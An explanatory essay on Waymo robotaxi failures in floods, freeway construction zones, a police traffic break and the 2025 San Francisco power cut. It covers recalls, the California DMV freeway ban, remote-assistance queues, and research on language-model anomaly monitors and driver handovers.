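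The next severe test came in San Francisco on 18 November, when downtown had 2.31 inches of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m. The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck in flooded streets. One passenger waited half an hour at a flooded junction before staff got her car into the right-hand lane.

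Some of these cars may have been too cautious. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes one that stopped in a flooded crosswalk while other drivers went around it. But CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes another as disabled, which suggests it had gone in too far. Stopping in shallow water is much better than floating into a creek, although a stopped car can block an ambulance. Determining how many of the cars made a reasonable choice would require their own data.

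Waymo paused earlier the next time, stopping its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of forecast storms. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". Seven months after the San Antonio incident, suspending service was still an important part of Waymo's response to floods.

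### People drive into floods too

Ashley and Ashley (2008), in *Flood Fatalities in the United States*, compiled records of flood deaths from 1959 to 2005 and found that 63% occurred in vehicles. This figure is a share of deaths, so it does not show how dangerous a typical crossing is. Some victims may not have chosen to drive into the water, because a flood can also reach a car already on the road.

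In *The Flood-Related Behaviour of River Users in Australia*, Peden, Franklin and Leggat (2018) found that 35.7% of the 676 river users surveyed said they had driven through floodwater. River users may not be typical drivers, and a "yes" could refer to a shallow puddle or a dangerous torrent. The survey also could not include people who had died driving through floodwater.

People can see a hazard and still not know what to do. A driver who stops at a flood has noticed it and may have several minutes to think. The difficulty is judging how dangerous the water is and resisting reasons to go on, whereas the MIT experiments measured how little time people need to notice a hazard.

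One of those reasons is seeing other cars get across. A successful crossing is evidence about depth, especially if the driver notices how far the water comes up the other car's wheels. It can also mislead, because a pickup truck sits higher than a small car and the water may still be rising. An automated car could use the same evidence, and its lidar could measure the other vehicle's height above the water fairly precisely. The passenger's account from Atlanta suggests her car either didn't use this evidence or gave it too little weight, since it chose the deeper lane while traffic moved in the other one.

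Engineers normally design an automated car's planning software to favour progress and avoid blocking traffic. If they give these goals too much weight, the car may keep going as a driver in a hurry would. Passengers can influence a human driver by urging them to continue or to turn back. The car in San Antonio had nobody inside who could object.

Past success may be the most misleading influence. Suppose a driver has crossed floodwater n times without trouble and treats every crossing as alike. A standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of failure next time at

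1/(n + 2).

After ten safe crossings, the estimated chance of being swept away is still about 8%. If being swept away is 1,000 times as bad as turning round, the driver should cross only when the chance is below 0.1%, which would take about a thousand safe crossings. Few people have nearly that much experience, but a handful of safe crossings can make them confident.

A fleet of thousands of cars could make a thousand water crossings in one wet day, but nearly all would be through shallow water and would provide very little information about a creek flowing over a road. Software that learns by imitating people could pick up the same bias, because most recordings of drivers entering water will show them coming out on the other side. Waymo has not disclosed whether anything like this contributed to the San Antonio incident.

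## Closed freeway lanes and a police traffic break, 2026

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that construction crews had closed, and one tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo's software had surely detected thousands of cones and patrol cars before. These situations were unusual because people had temporarily changed the rules of the road.

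### From Phoenix to the California ban

The table's April and May entries come from recall report 26E035, which Waymo filed with NHTSA in June and amended in July. The later counts come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, which took them from the November recall documents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
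| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again and updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Limited where the cars drove |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Suspended freeway rides in all its markets on 11 November |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars, and all of them had the new software by 29 June. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the service restarting in late July.

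In the best-known of the autumn incidents, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car came up behind California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that patrol cars doing this weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on so that nobody can pass, usually to let crews clear debris or deal with a crash further on. The Waymo car tried to get by and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

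California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo suspended freeway rides elsewhere the same day but kept testing with trained staff behind the wheel, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November, one about closed freeway lanes and the other about police officers who direct traffic by hand at junctions. Each apparently covers its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes. At the end of November, its only remedy for closed lanes was to stay off freeways. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless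 cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins says that Waymo had already sent out an update for the freeway problems, but he seems to mix up the two recalls.

### How a car can recognise the cones and still drive between them

In its filing, Waymo attributed the May entries to its software failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It did not state which cause applied to which car. For Phoenix, it mentioned only the first cause, since those cars did not recognise the signs that closed the ramps.

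Recognising a closed lane is harder than recognising a cone. Cones 40 centimetres wide, placed every 30 metres, block little more than 1% of the line they mark, and hitting one does hardly any damage to a car. Measuring shapes and distances can help a car avoid a mattress it can't identify, but at a lane closure the same measurements show a clear lane with a few small objects along its edge. The software has to treat the row of cones as a barrier, even though a car could easily drive through it.

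The second cause can put a car in the closed lane even when the software has recognised everything correctly. Planning software commonly gives each possible path a cost and picks the cheapest. A simple version is

cost = p × C + q × L,

where p is the chance of a collision, C the cost of a collision, q the probability that the lane is closed and L the penalty for driving in a closed lane.

Suppose traffic is leaving a lane that is about to close, and a van is merging in front of the car. Staying in the open lane carries a 1% chance of a collision. Moving between the cones into the empty lane cuts the chance to 0.1%. If C is 1,000, multiplying it by each chance gives 10 for staying and 1 for moving, and moving also adds the penalty.

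With L set at 5, the penalty for moving is at most 6, so the car enters the closed lane even if it calculates a 100% probability that the lane is closed, and better recognition would make no difference. With L at 20, the car stays where it is at 100% but still enters if it calculates a probability below 45%. Poor recognition and poorly chosen priorities can therefore combine to produce the same mistake, which may be why Waymo wrote "and/or". These numbers are illustrative because Waymo has not published its own.

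A passenger's account of a drive in May fits this explanation. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade as telling reporters that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, he recalls construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and says that the car sped up. A passenger could not tell whether it sped up to get clear of merging traffic or because its software had misclassified the closed lane as open.

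With a very large penalty, such as L = 1,000, the car would accept a guaranteed collision with the van to avoid putting its wheels in an empty lane. The right penalty depends on what is in the closed lane, and the car often cannot see that, such as a worker standing behind a parked truck. At 65 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 75 metres to stop.

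As a sensible precaution, the June update therefore made the car slow down whenever it detects that it may be in a construction zone. At 25 mph, it needs only about 15 metres to stop. Slowing down also leaves time for remote assistance, which the update expanded for cars that have already entered a zone. But if the car has misjudged the lane, it may slow down in front of fast traffic.

Waymo's December 2025 school-bus recall involved a similar conflict of priorities. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on too early because the software classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped.

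### What people infer from cones and a weaving patrol car

Drivers know that someone put the cones on the freeway, presumably to keep traffic out because of people at work, missing road surface or a crash. A driver who understands this won't treat a wide gap between two cones as an entrance, and can also expect hazards such as slow trucks and people on foot beyond the cones.

Psychologists have studied how people work out purposes from actions. Lake and colleagues describe evidence that even infants expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. One way to model this ability is to run planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and finds actions that serve it, whereas an observer starts with the actions and asks which goal would make them sensible:

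P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

Weaving slowly across every lane is a very inefficient way to travel, so a patrol car's driver who does this is probably not trying to get somewhere. Suppose a motorist believes that one in 50 patrol cars with flashing lights is holding traffic back, while the rest are on their way somewhere. Suppose also that half of those holding traffic back would weave like this, compared with one in a thousand of the others. After seeing the weaving, the motorist should put the probability that the police are holding traffic back at about 91%.

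If a whole line of traffic slows and nobody overtakes, the drivers in front have probably seen a reason. Each driver may just be copying the one ahead, so many cars slowing is weaker evidence than it seems, but there is still little reason to be the first to pass.

Hogan's own first traffic break suggests that a driver can respond correctly without the full explanation. He had recently moved to California, had never heard of the practice and was "plenty confused", but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He had worked out that an officer swerving in front of him did not want him to pass. This is one motorist's memory, and a journalist who had driven past a roadblock might be less likely to write about it. His response matches what the common claim would predict of people, except that he was far from certain about what he was seeing.

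Waymo has not publicly explained why its car behaved differently. One possibility is that the software identified the police cars correctly but treated them as ordinary slow vehicles. Drivers normally overtake a slow lorry, and a patrol car that weaves to one side leaves a gap on the other. In that case, the software could have labelled every vehicle and even predicted its path without recognising that the police were weaving to hold traffic back. A vision-language model might recognise this, but its output would have to arrive in time and influence the car's planning enough to stop it from overtaking.

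People also understand that an instruction stays in force when the person who gave it is out of sight. The recall over hand signals followed a crash in which a Waymo car stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer, and then seems to have stopped following the instruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which mostly repackages other coverage, dates the crash to 8 May and says that passing traffic blocked the car's view before it rolled forward and hit another vehicle. A federal crash report from Austin that month, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a similar low-speed collision at a junction where police were directing traffic, with no reported injuries. It may be the same crash.

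If the software did drop the instruction once it lost sight of the officer, it discarded information it still needed, as Uber's software did with Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions in Tempe. The car needs to remember the officer's signal, but it also needs a way to decide when the signal no longer applies, since officers leave junctions without waving to every driver.

### Do people enter closed lanes less often?

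Road crews park trucks with crash cushions behind workers because human drivers enter closed lanes too. Journalists tend to assume that people rarely make this mistake. Hawkins, for example, thinks most human drivers would have had no problem with the situations that led to the ban. He may be right, but testing this would require knowing how often people and Waymo's cars each enter closed lanes, per closure they pass. Neither the June recall report nor the DMV's published statement compares Waymo with human drivers. Before it decided on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, but the filing leaves out the figures.

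Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, or roughly 2.6 million between 1 October and 6 November. The eight closed-lane incidents in that period amount to about one per 330,000 trips. Most city trips don't use a freeway. If one in ten did, the rate would be about one per 33,000 freeway trips, which is as many as a commuter would make in 45 years of taking the freeway to work and back every day.

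It isn't obvious whether an ordinary driver enters a closed freeway lane more or less than once in 45 years. The 45-year estimate depends heavily on the assumed share of trips that use freeways. If half of all trips did, the commuter would enter a closed lane about once in 225 years. If some incidents in the recall documents involved several cars at one closure, Waymo's true rate is higher.

Even if people and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes at the same rate, they would pose different risks to road crews. When one person misreads a closure, the next driver often reads it differently. Waymo's cars share software, so whatever misleads one can mislead others. Five of the six entries in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. Crews already plan for an occasional lost driver, but several cars making the same mistake in one night are harder to guard against.

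People and automated cars probably also enter closed lanes for different reasons. Someone who drives into a work zone may be drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and would have stayed out if they had noticed the cones. An automated car that detects the cones but still plans a route through the closed lane has a fault that better sensors would not fix. Waymo therefore compares less well with attentive drivers than with average ones, as it does on crash rates in general. But a software change could remove the fault from every car at once, whereas warnings against using a phone have not stopped all drivers from doing so.

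### What Waymo and the DMV disagree about

Waymo and the DMV agree that the cars entered the construction zones. The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places with workers, vehicles and equipment. It noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

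In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo replied that its "recent freeway construction zone encounters" had involved no injuries or collisions. In the same statement, Waymo described its wider suspension as a safety measure and did not mention the traffic break. When Waymo announced the recall, it said that cars may enter closed lanes in unusual circumstances.

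Eleven entries without a collision do not show that the risk was low. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be a 31% chance of seeing none in eleven (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). The DMV did not have to wait for an injury before acting on a risk like that. However, its phrase "imminent hazard" is a legal judgement, and the agency has not published an estimate of the risk.

The recalls and the ban also cover slightly different problems. By Waymo's description, one recall is about closed freeway lanes and the other is about hand signals at junctions, so neither covers a traffic break on an open freeway. Waymo will still have to address traffic breaks to satisfy the DMV, because the conditions for lifting the ban cover emergency vehicles.

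### Fixing one situation at a time

Closed-lane incidents happened again after each of Waymo's first three responses. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo improved how its cars handled ramp closures, but cars then drove between cones in the Bay Area. It updated the software in June, but the incidents resumed by October. According to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, the limits Waymo placed on its cars on 6 November were also meant to prevent such incidents, but three more happened on 9 November.

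Some of these repairs may have been too narrow. Ramp signs and a row of cones both mean that a road is closed, but software can learn to respond to one and not the other. The June update also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Police often run a traffic break on open road well before the place they are protecting, so the improvement might never take effect during one.

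The June update patched one situation, but it also changed the priority that the software gives to construction zones in general, which should help with many kinds of closures. Waymo has not disclosed whether the new priority was still too low in some situations or the cars still failed to recognise some closures.

Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, has another explanation. He told The Verge, in remarks quoted by Clubic, that Waymo has struggled with details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to end-to-end software. He said such software can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual context. This conflicts with Waymo's statement to Axios that it had rejected pure end-to-end systems. Much of Waymo's software still learns from examples, so Koopman could be right about the effect even if he has overstated the change in design.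 An outsider cannot check this without knowing how the planning software chose those paths.

The school-bus recall shows how a repair or improvement in one part of the software can cause trouble in another. Waymo's cars had long had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, but the problem appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software began to classify stopped cars as being in the way.

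Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, one of them passed a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

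The June update may have helped even though Waymo's cars entered closures again afterward. Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September and had more cars by November than in June. If the update halved the chance of entering a given closure while the cars passed twice as many closures, the number of entries would stay the same. Waymo could show whether the update helped by publishing how many closures its cars passed correctly before and after it.

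The number of different situations matters too. If closures could go wrong in a thousand equally common arrangements, ten repairs that each fixed one arrangement would prevent only 1% of the failures. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as Waymo's sixth, after recalls involving gates and chains, utility poles, towed vehicles, school buses and floods. The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger, since a company has to file a recall even for a fault it has already fixed, but the list shows how varied the situations have been.

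Hogan expects Waymo's cars to learn "recall by recall", much as people do. But he handled his first traffic break correctly without having got one wrong before, which counts against the comparison. Waymo needs to show the DMV that its cars can come closer to handling unfamiliar situations correctly the first time. Replaying the Burlingame closure in a simulator would show only whether the new software handles that closure. A better test would use closures and police manoeuvres that Waymo's engineers had not seen when they wrote the update.

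## The San Francisco power cut of 2025 and the problem of what to do when unsure

On Saturday 20 December 2025, eleven months before the California ban, a substation fire cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility company PG&E's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and many Waymo cars held back when they should have kept going, the opposite of their mistake on the freeways. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve round them.

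Dark traffic lights are familiar, and the rule for them is well known. California law requires drivers to stop and then go when it is safe, and Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The trouble came from an extra precaution dating from Waymo's early service. In some cases, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

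### A backlog of requests

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The first signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or sending them back to depots.

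Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

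Lost phone connections may also have contributed to the stops. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* attributes the stops to this. Waymo's explanation mentions only the surge in requests. Both explanations could be true, since a car without a connection gets no answer even if staff are free. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. But requiring a connection does not explain why a car that loses it should wait in a junction instead of at the kerb.

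### What the cars blocked

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) sets out the city's side. The agency found reports of 42 separate incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. Three incidents affected the fire department:

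- At 2:20 p.m., the first crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car in the way and had to spend time moving it.
- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on its route and arrived 40 minutes late.
- Shortly after 5:30 p.m., a Waymo car on Grant Avenue blocked a crew on its way to another fire.

The first of these happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog doesn't explain it.

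Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor was meanwhile texting Waymo's chief executive the locations of stopped cars. Waymo had had some warning of this weakness from an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and the mayor also had to send a text.

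Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending service does not clear the road, because the cars still have to drive somewhere. The city's figures are probably too low, since its staff were busy with the emergency and had no system for recording problems with automated cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city has records of at least four such incidents.

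### Why seventy people were not enough

An invented example shows how Waymo's 70 or so remote staff can be plenty on most days and far too few in a power cut. Suppose that:

- 2,500 cars share 70 staff
- each request takes two minutes to answer
- each car normally drives for two hours between requests.

The staff then receive about 20 requests a minute, which keeps 41 of them busy on average. If the cars need help independently, the number of busy staff typically differs from that average by about √41, or 6. The 70 staff are almost never all busy at once, so cars hardly ever have to queue.

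Now the power fails in a district where 400 of the cars are driving. Each reaches a dark signal after every five minutes of driving and asks for confirmation at half of them, so it drives for only ten minutes between requests. Even if no car had to queue, the staff would receive about 50 requests a minute, but they can answer only 35. The queue grows until enough cars are standing still to bring new requests down to that rate:

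400/(10 + W) + 2,100/(120 + W) = 35,

where W is the number of minutes between a request and its answer. The solution is about 11 minutes. At any moment, just over half of the 400 cars are standing still. A car that meets a confusing construction site in another city also waits 11 minutes, because it uses the same staff.

At these rates, the cars would make about 1,000 long stops in the 55 minutes from 5 p.m. until Waymo suspended service. The assumptions are not wildly inconsistent with what happened, so far as can be judged, since Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long each took.

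Doubling the staff to 140 would remove the queue in this example, but about 100 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. If the cars instead requested help at one dark signal in ten rather than one in two, requests would fall to about 25 a minute and the original 70 people could keep up. Waymo chose something like the second option. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so the cars can rely more on their own reading of a dark signal. It also added an automatic alert for sudden rises in requests, so its managers can step in sooner.

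The region marking helps only with power cuts. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state for standards on how automated cars should operate during emergencies and major events.

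Experts had made similar demands soon after the power cut. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

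Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that the new rules needed to address, because its cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. That may be true, but the main problem is delay, because a car that is right 99% of the time still adds to a queue if it has to request confirmation before proceeding. The city's proposal to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a company's fleet addresses this more directly.

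### How people handle dark signals

Human drivers also had trouble that evening. Waymo mentions erratic behaviour by other drivers, police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home. A driver who fails to notice a dark signal may cross the junction at full speed, which is more dangerous than stopping for too long.

A human driver who is unsure whose turn it is has nobody to ask, and will usually edge forward after a few seconds to see whether the others give way. People have an advantage here because thousands of them can do this at once without queuing for advice. This keeps them moving, but it doesn't show that they cross safely. Neither Waymo nor the city reported how many human drivers ran dark signals or crashed at them, so Waymo's 7,000 crossings may have been safer, on average, than those of the people around them.

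### Where a car can stop

An alarm is useful only if a safe action follows it. Hodge and colleagues describe deploying a system as including decisions about how to assess an alert, what safe action to take, and how to fix the cause. The obvious action for an unsure car is to stop, but how safe that is depends on where it stops.

A stopped car on a quiet street is mostly a nuisance, because other drivers can see it in time and go round it. In a junction, it can block two roads at once. A car waiting behind the stop line blocks only its own lane, so it should get its answer before it enters the junction.

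Stopping on a freeway is dangerous because of the traffic behind. Suppose a driver follows a van with a two-second gap, and the van swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped car. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, they will hit the stopped car at about 57 mph on a 65 mph freeway. On a 25 mph street, the same driver would hit it at about 15 mph, with roughly a fourteenth of the energy.

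Even a quiet street is a bad place to stop if a fire engine needs to get through, so an automated car has to account for who needs the road as well as its own location. San Francisco sends automated-car companies messages about areas to avoid, and it sent two about the fire near Grant Avenue within five minutes. The dispatcher was still on hold about the car there 21 minutes after the first message.

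Law professor Bryant Walker Smith questions whether a car that simply pauses in a lane has reached a "minimal risk condition". He argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the term's engineering definition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a company could count almost any stop as a successful fallback.

The length of the wait matters too. Let r be the harm that a car avoids, on average, by waiting for confirmation, and w the harm it does in each minute that it blocks the road. Waiting for W minutes is worthwhile only if

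w × W < r.

If getting confirmation justifies blocking a junction for up to five minutes, a car should wait for an answer that takes two minutes but not one that takes eleven. When an ambulance is behind the car, waiting does so much harm that the car should clear the lane at once. Waymo's cars waited for an answer however long it took, which made sense only while answers came quickly.

### A fast alarm and a slow judgement

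A car would need less outside help if it could work out for itself whether something odd matters, and keep moving safely while it did so. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, designed a method for this called AESOP. It works as follows:

1. An object detector describes the current scene in words. A small language model compares this description with stored ones of ordinary past scenes, much as the comparison method of Ronecker and colleagues does with images. If even the most similar are not similar enough, the software raises an alarm.
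2. The alarm starts a large language model, which reads the description and a list of possible fallbacks. It answers either that the robot can carry on or that it should use a particular fallback.
3. Until the answer arrives, the planning software keeps the robot on a course from which it can still carry out any fallback on the list.

The last step is what sets the method apart from earlier language-model monitors. The planner calculates a normal plan, numbered 0, and one plan for each fallback. It makes the normal plan as good as possible, for example by getting close to the destination, while every plan obeys the robot's physical limits and the following constraints:

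- x_i(T + 1) is in R_i: by the end of the plan, fallback i has brought the robot into its own safe region
- u_i(0) = u_0(0): the first action of every fallback is the same as that of the normal plan
- u_i(k) = u_j(k) for k = 0 to K: all fallbacks share the same actions for the first K steps.

Here x is the robot's state, such as its position and speed, u is the control action, T is the length of the plan and K is the longest time the large model may take. The second constraint ensures that the robot's next move never rules out the fallbacks. The third lets the robot start on a fallback before it knows which one it will need. Suppose a car could escape into a lay-by on the right or a side street on the left. It cannot steer towards either yet, but it can slow down in its lane, which suits both.

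Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can find such plans at the start, at least one fallback will always remain possible and the robot will reach the chosen region within T + 1 steps of the alarm. The proof assumes that the large model answers in time and that the robot moves as the equations predict. It does not cover whether the model picks the right fallback. On a road, another driver could also take the lay-by first.

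In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always brought the drone to the region the language model had chosen. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for an escape only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. The researchers also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, the test drone flew elsewhere. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm, but the large model correctly judged it harmless and the drone landed as planned.

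The delay is harder to manage in a car. Detecting objects, comparing scenes and planning took less than a tenth of a second in total on a small onboard computer. The large models ran on remote computers, where GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. The simulated flights had allowed only 1.5 seconds. If a car detects a mattress seventy metres ahead, it can wait 3.1 seconds before braking and still stop in time, but only at speeds below about 60 km/h. At motorway speed, the plans would have to start with hard braking, which leaves little for the slow model to decide.

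Greater accuracy also takes more time. On simulated road scenes such as the stop sign on a billboard, the small model used on the drone flagged 69% of unusual scenes and 5% of ordinary ones. A larger model flagged 95% of unusual scenes at the same false alarm rate but took about a third of a second per scene. Both models were given perfect descriptions of the objects, which a real detector would not provide. At ten checks a second, a 5% false alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Each one would only make the car more cautious, which is much better than an emergency stop, but a car that is cautious most of the time would be slow and might hold up traffic.

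GPT-4's judgement was good but not reliable enough to trust alone. When given written descriptions of unusual situations for an air taxi, it chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models would probably do better.

Sinha and colleagues also compared images directly, without describing them in words. This method flagged 86% of unusual scenes, but its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% on routes that the stored images did not cover, a serious drawback for a taxi company expanding into new cities. Ronecker and colleagues continued this approach in 2025, but false alarms remained a problem. Newer vision-language-action models need no separate judge, although any reasoning they do before acting still takes time.

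If each car carried its own large model, the cars would not have to wait in a shared queue for answers during a power cut. A model on a remote computer could become unreachable if the phone network failed, just as human advisers can. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether the robot could choose a fallback automatically if no answer arrives by the deadline. A rule such as pulling over after thirty seconds without an answer might have kept many of the Waymo cars out of the way.

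### Handing over to a person in the car

As another fallback, some partly automated cars ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) reviews research on how long this takes. In several simulator experiments, drivers in urgent situations put their hands on the wheel or a foot on the brake after about one second on average. Zhang, de Winter and others confirmed in a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 experiments that people respond faster in more urgent situations.

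In an earlier experiment by Lu and others, people needed about seven seconds to learn how many cars were around them and where, and up to 20 seconds to learn their relative speeds as well. The MIT viewing times are far shorter because people can detect a hazard without knowing what is in the next lane.

Lu and colleagues tested whether danger speeds this up. They showed 32 students with driving licences animated motorway clips lasting between one and 20 seconds, some of which ended just short of a stationary car. After each clip, the students chose whether to brake, steer or do nothing, and then placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Danger made their placements less accurate after the one-second clips but made little difference after longer ones. The researchers suggest that the threat kept the students from looking in the mirror. A person who takes over in one second may therefore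 steer into a car they have not seen. A car at 100 km/h travels 194 metres in seven seconds, so a handover that takes that long would come too late to avoid a mattress 70 metres ahead.

A seven-second wait would be fine at a dark signal, because the car can stay at the stop line. Each car would also have its own helper, so cars would not have to queue for help during a power cut. But a robotaxi may be empty, or its passengers may be unable to drive.

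In San Francisco, emergency workers ended up moving Waymo's cars themselves, which the company lets them do by switching off the automated system. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of the city's emergency department said that they were becoming "default roadside assistance", according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. Waymo replied that emergency workers had asked for this ability and that it did not want to make it the default. Emergency workers are also hard to spare during a power cut. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 a.m. on the day of the outage, 58% more than usual.
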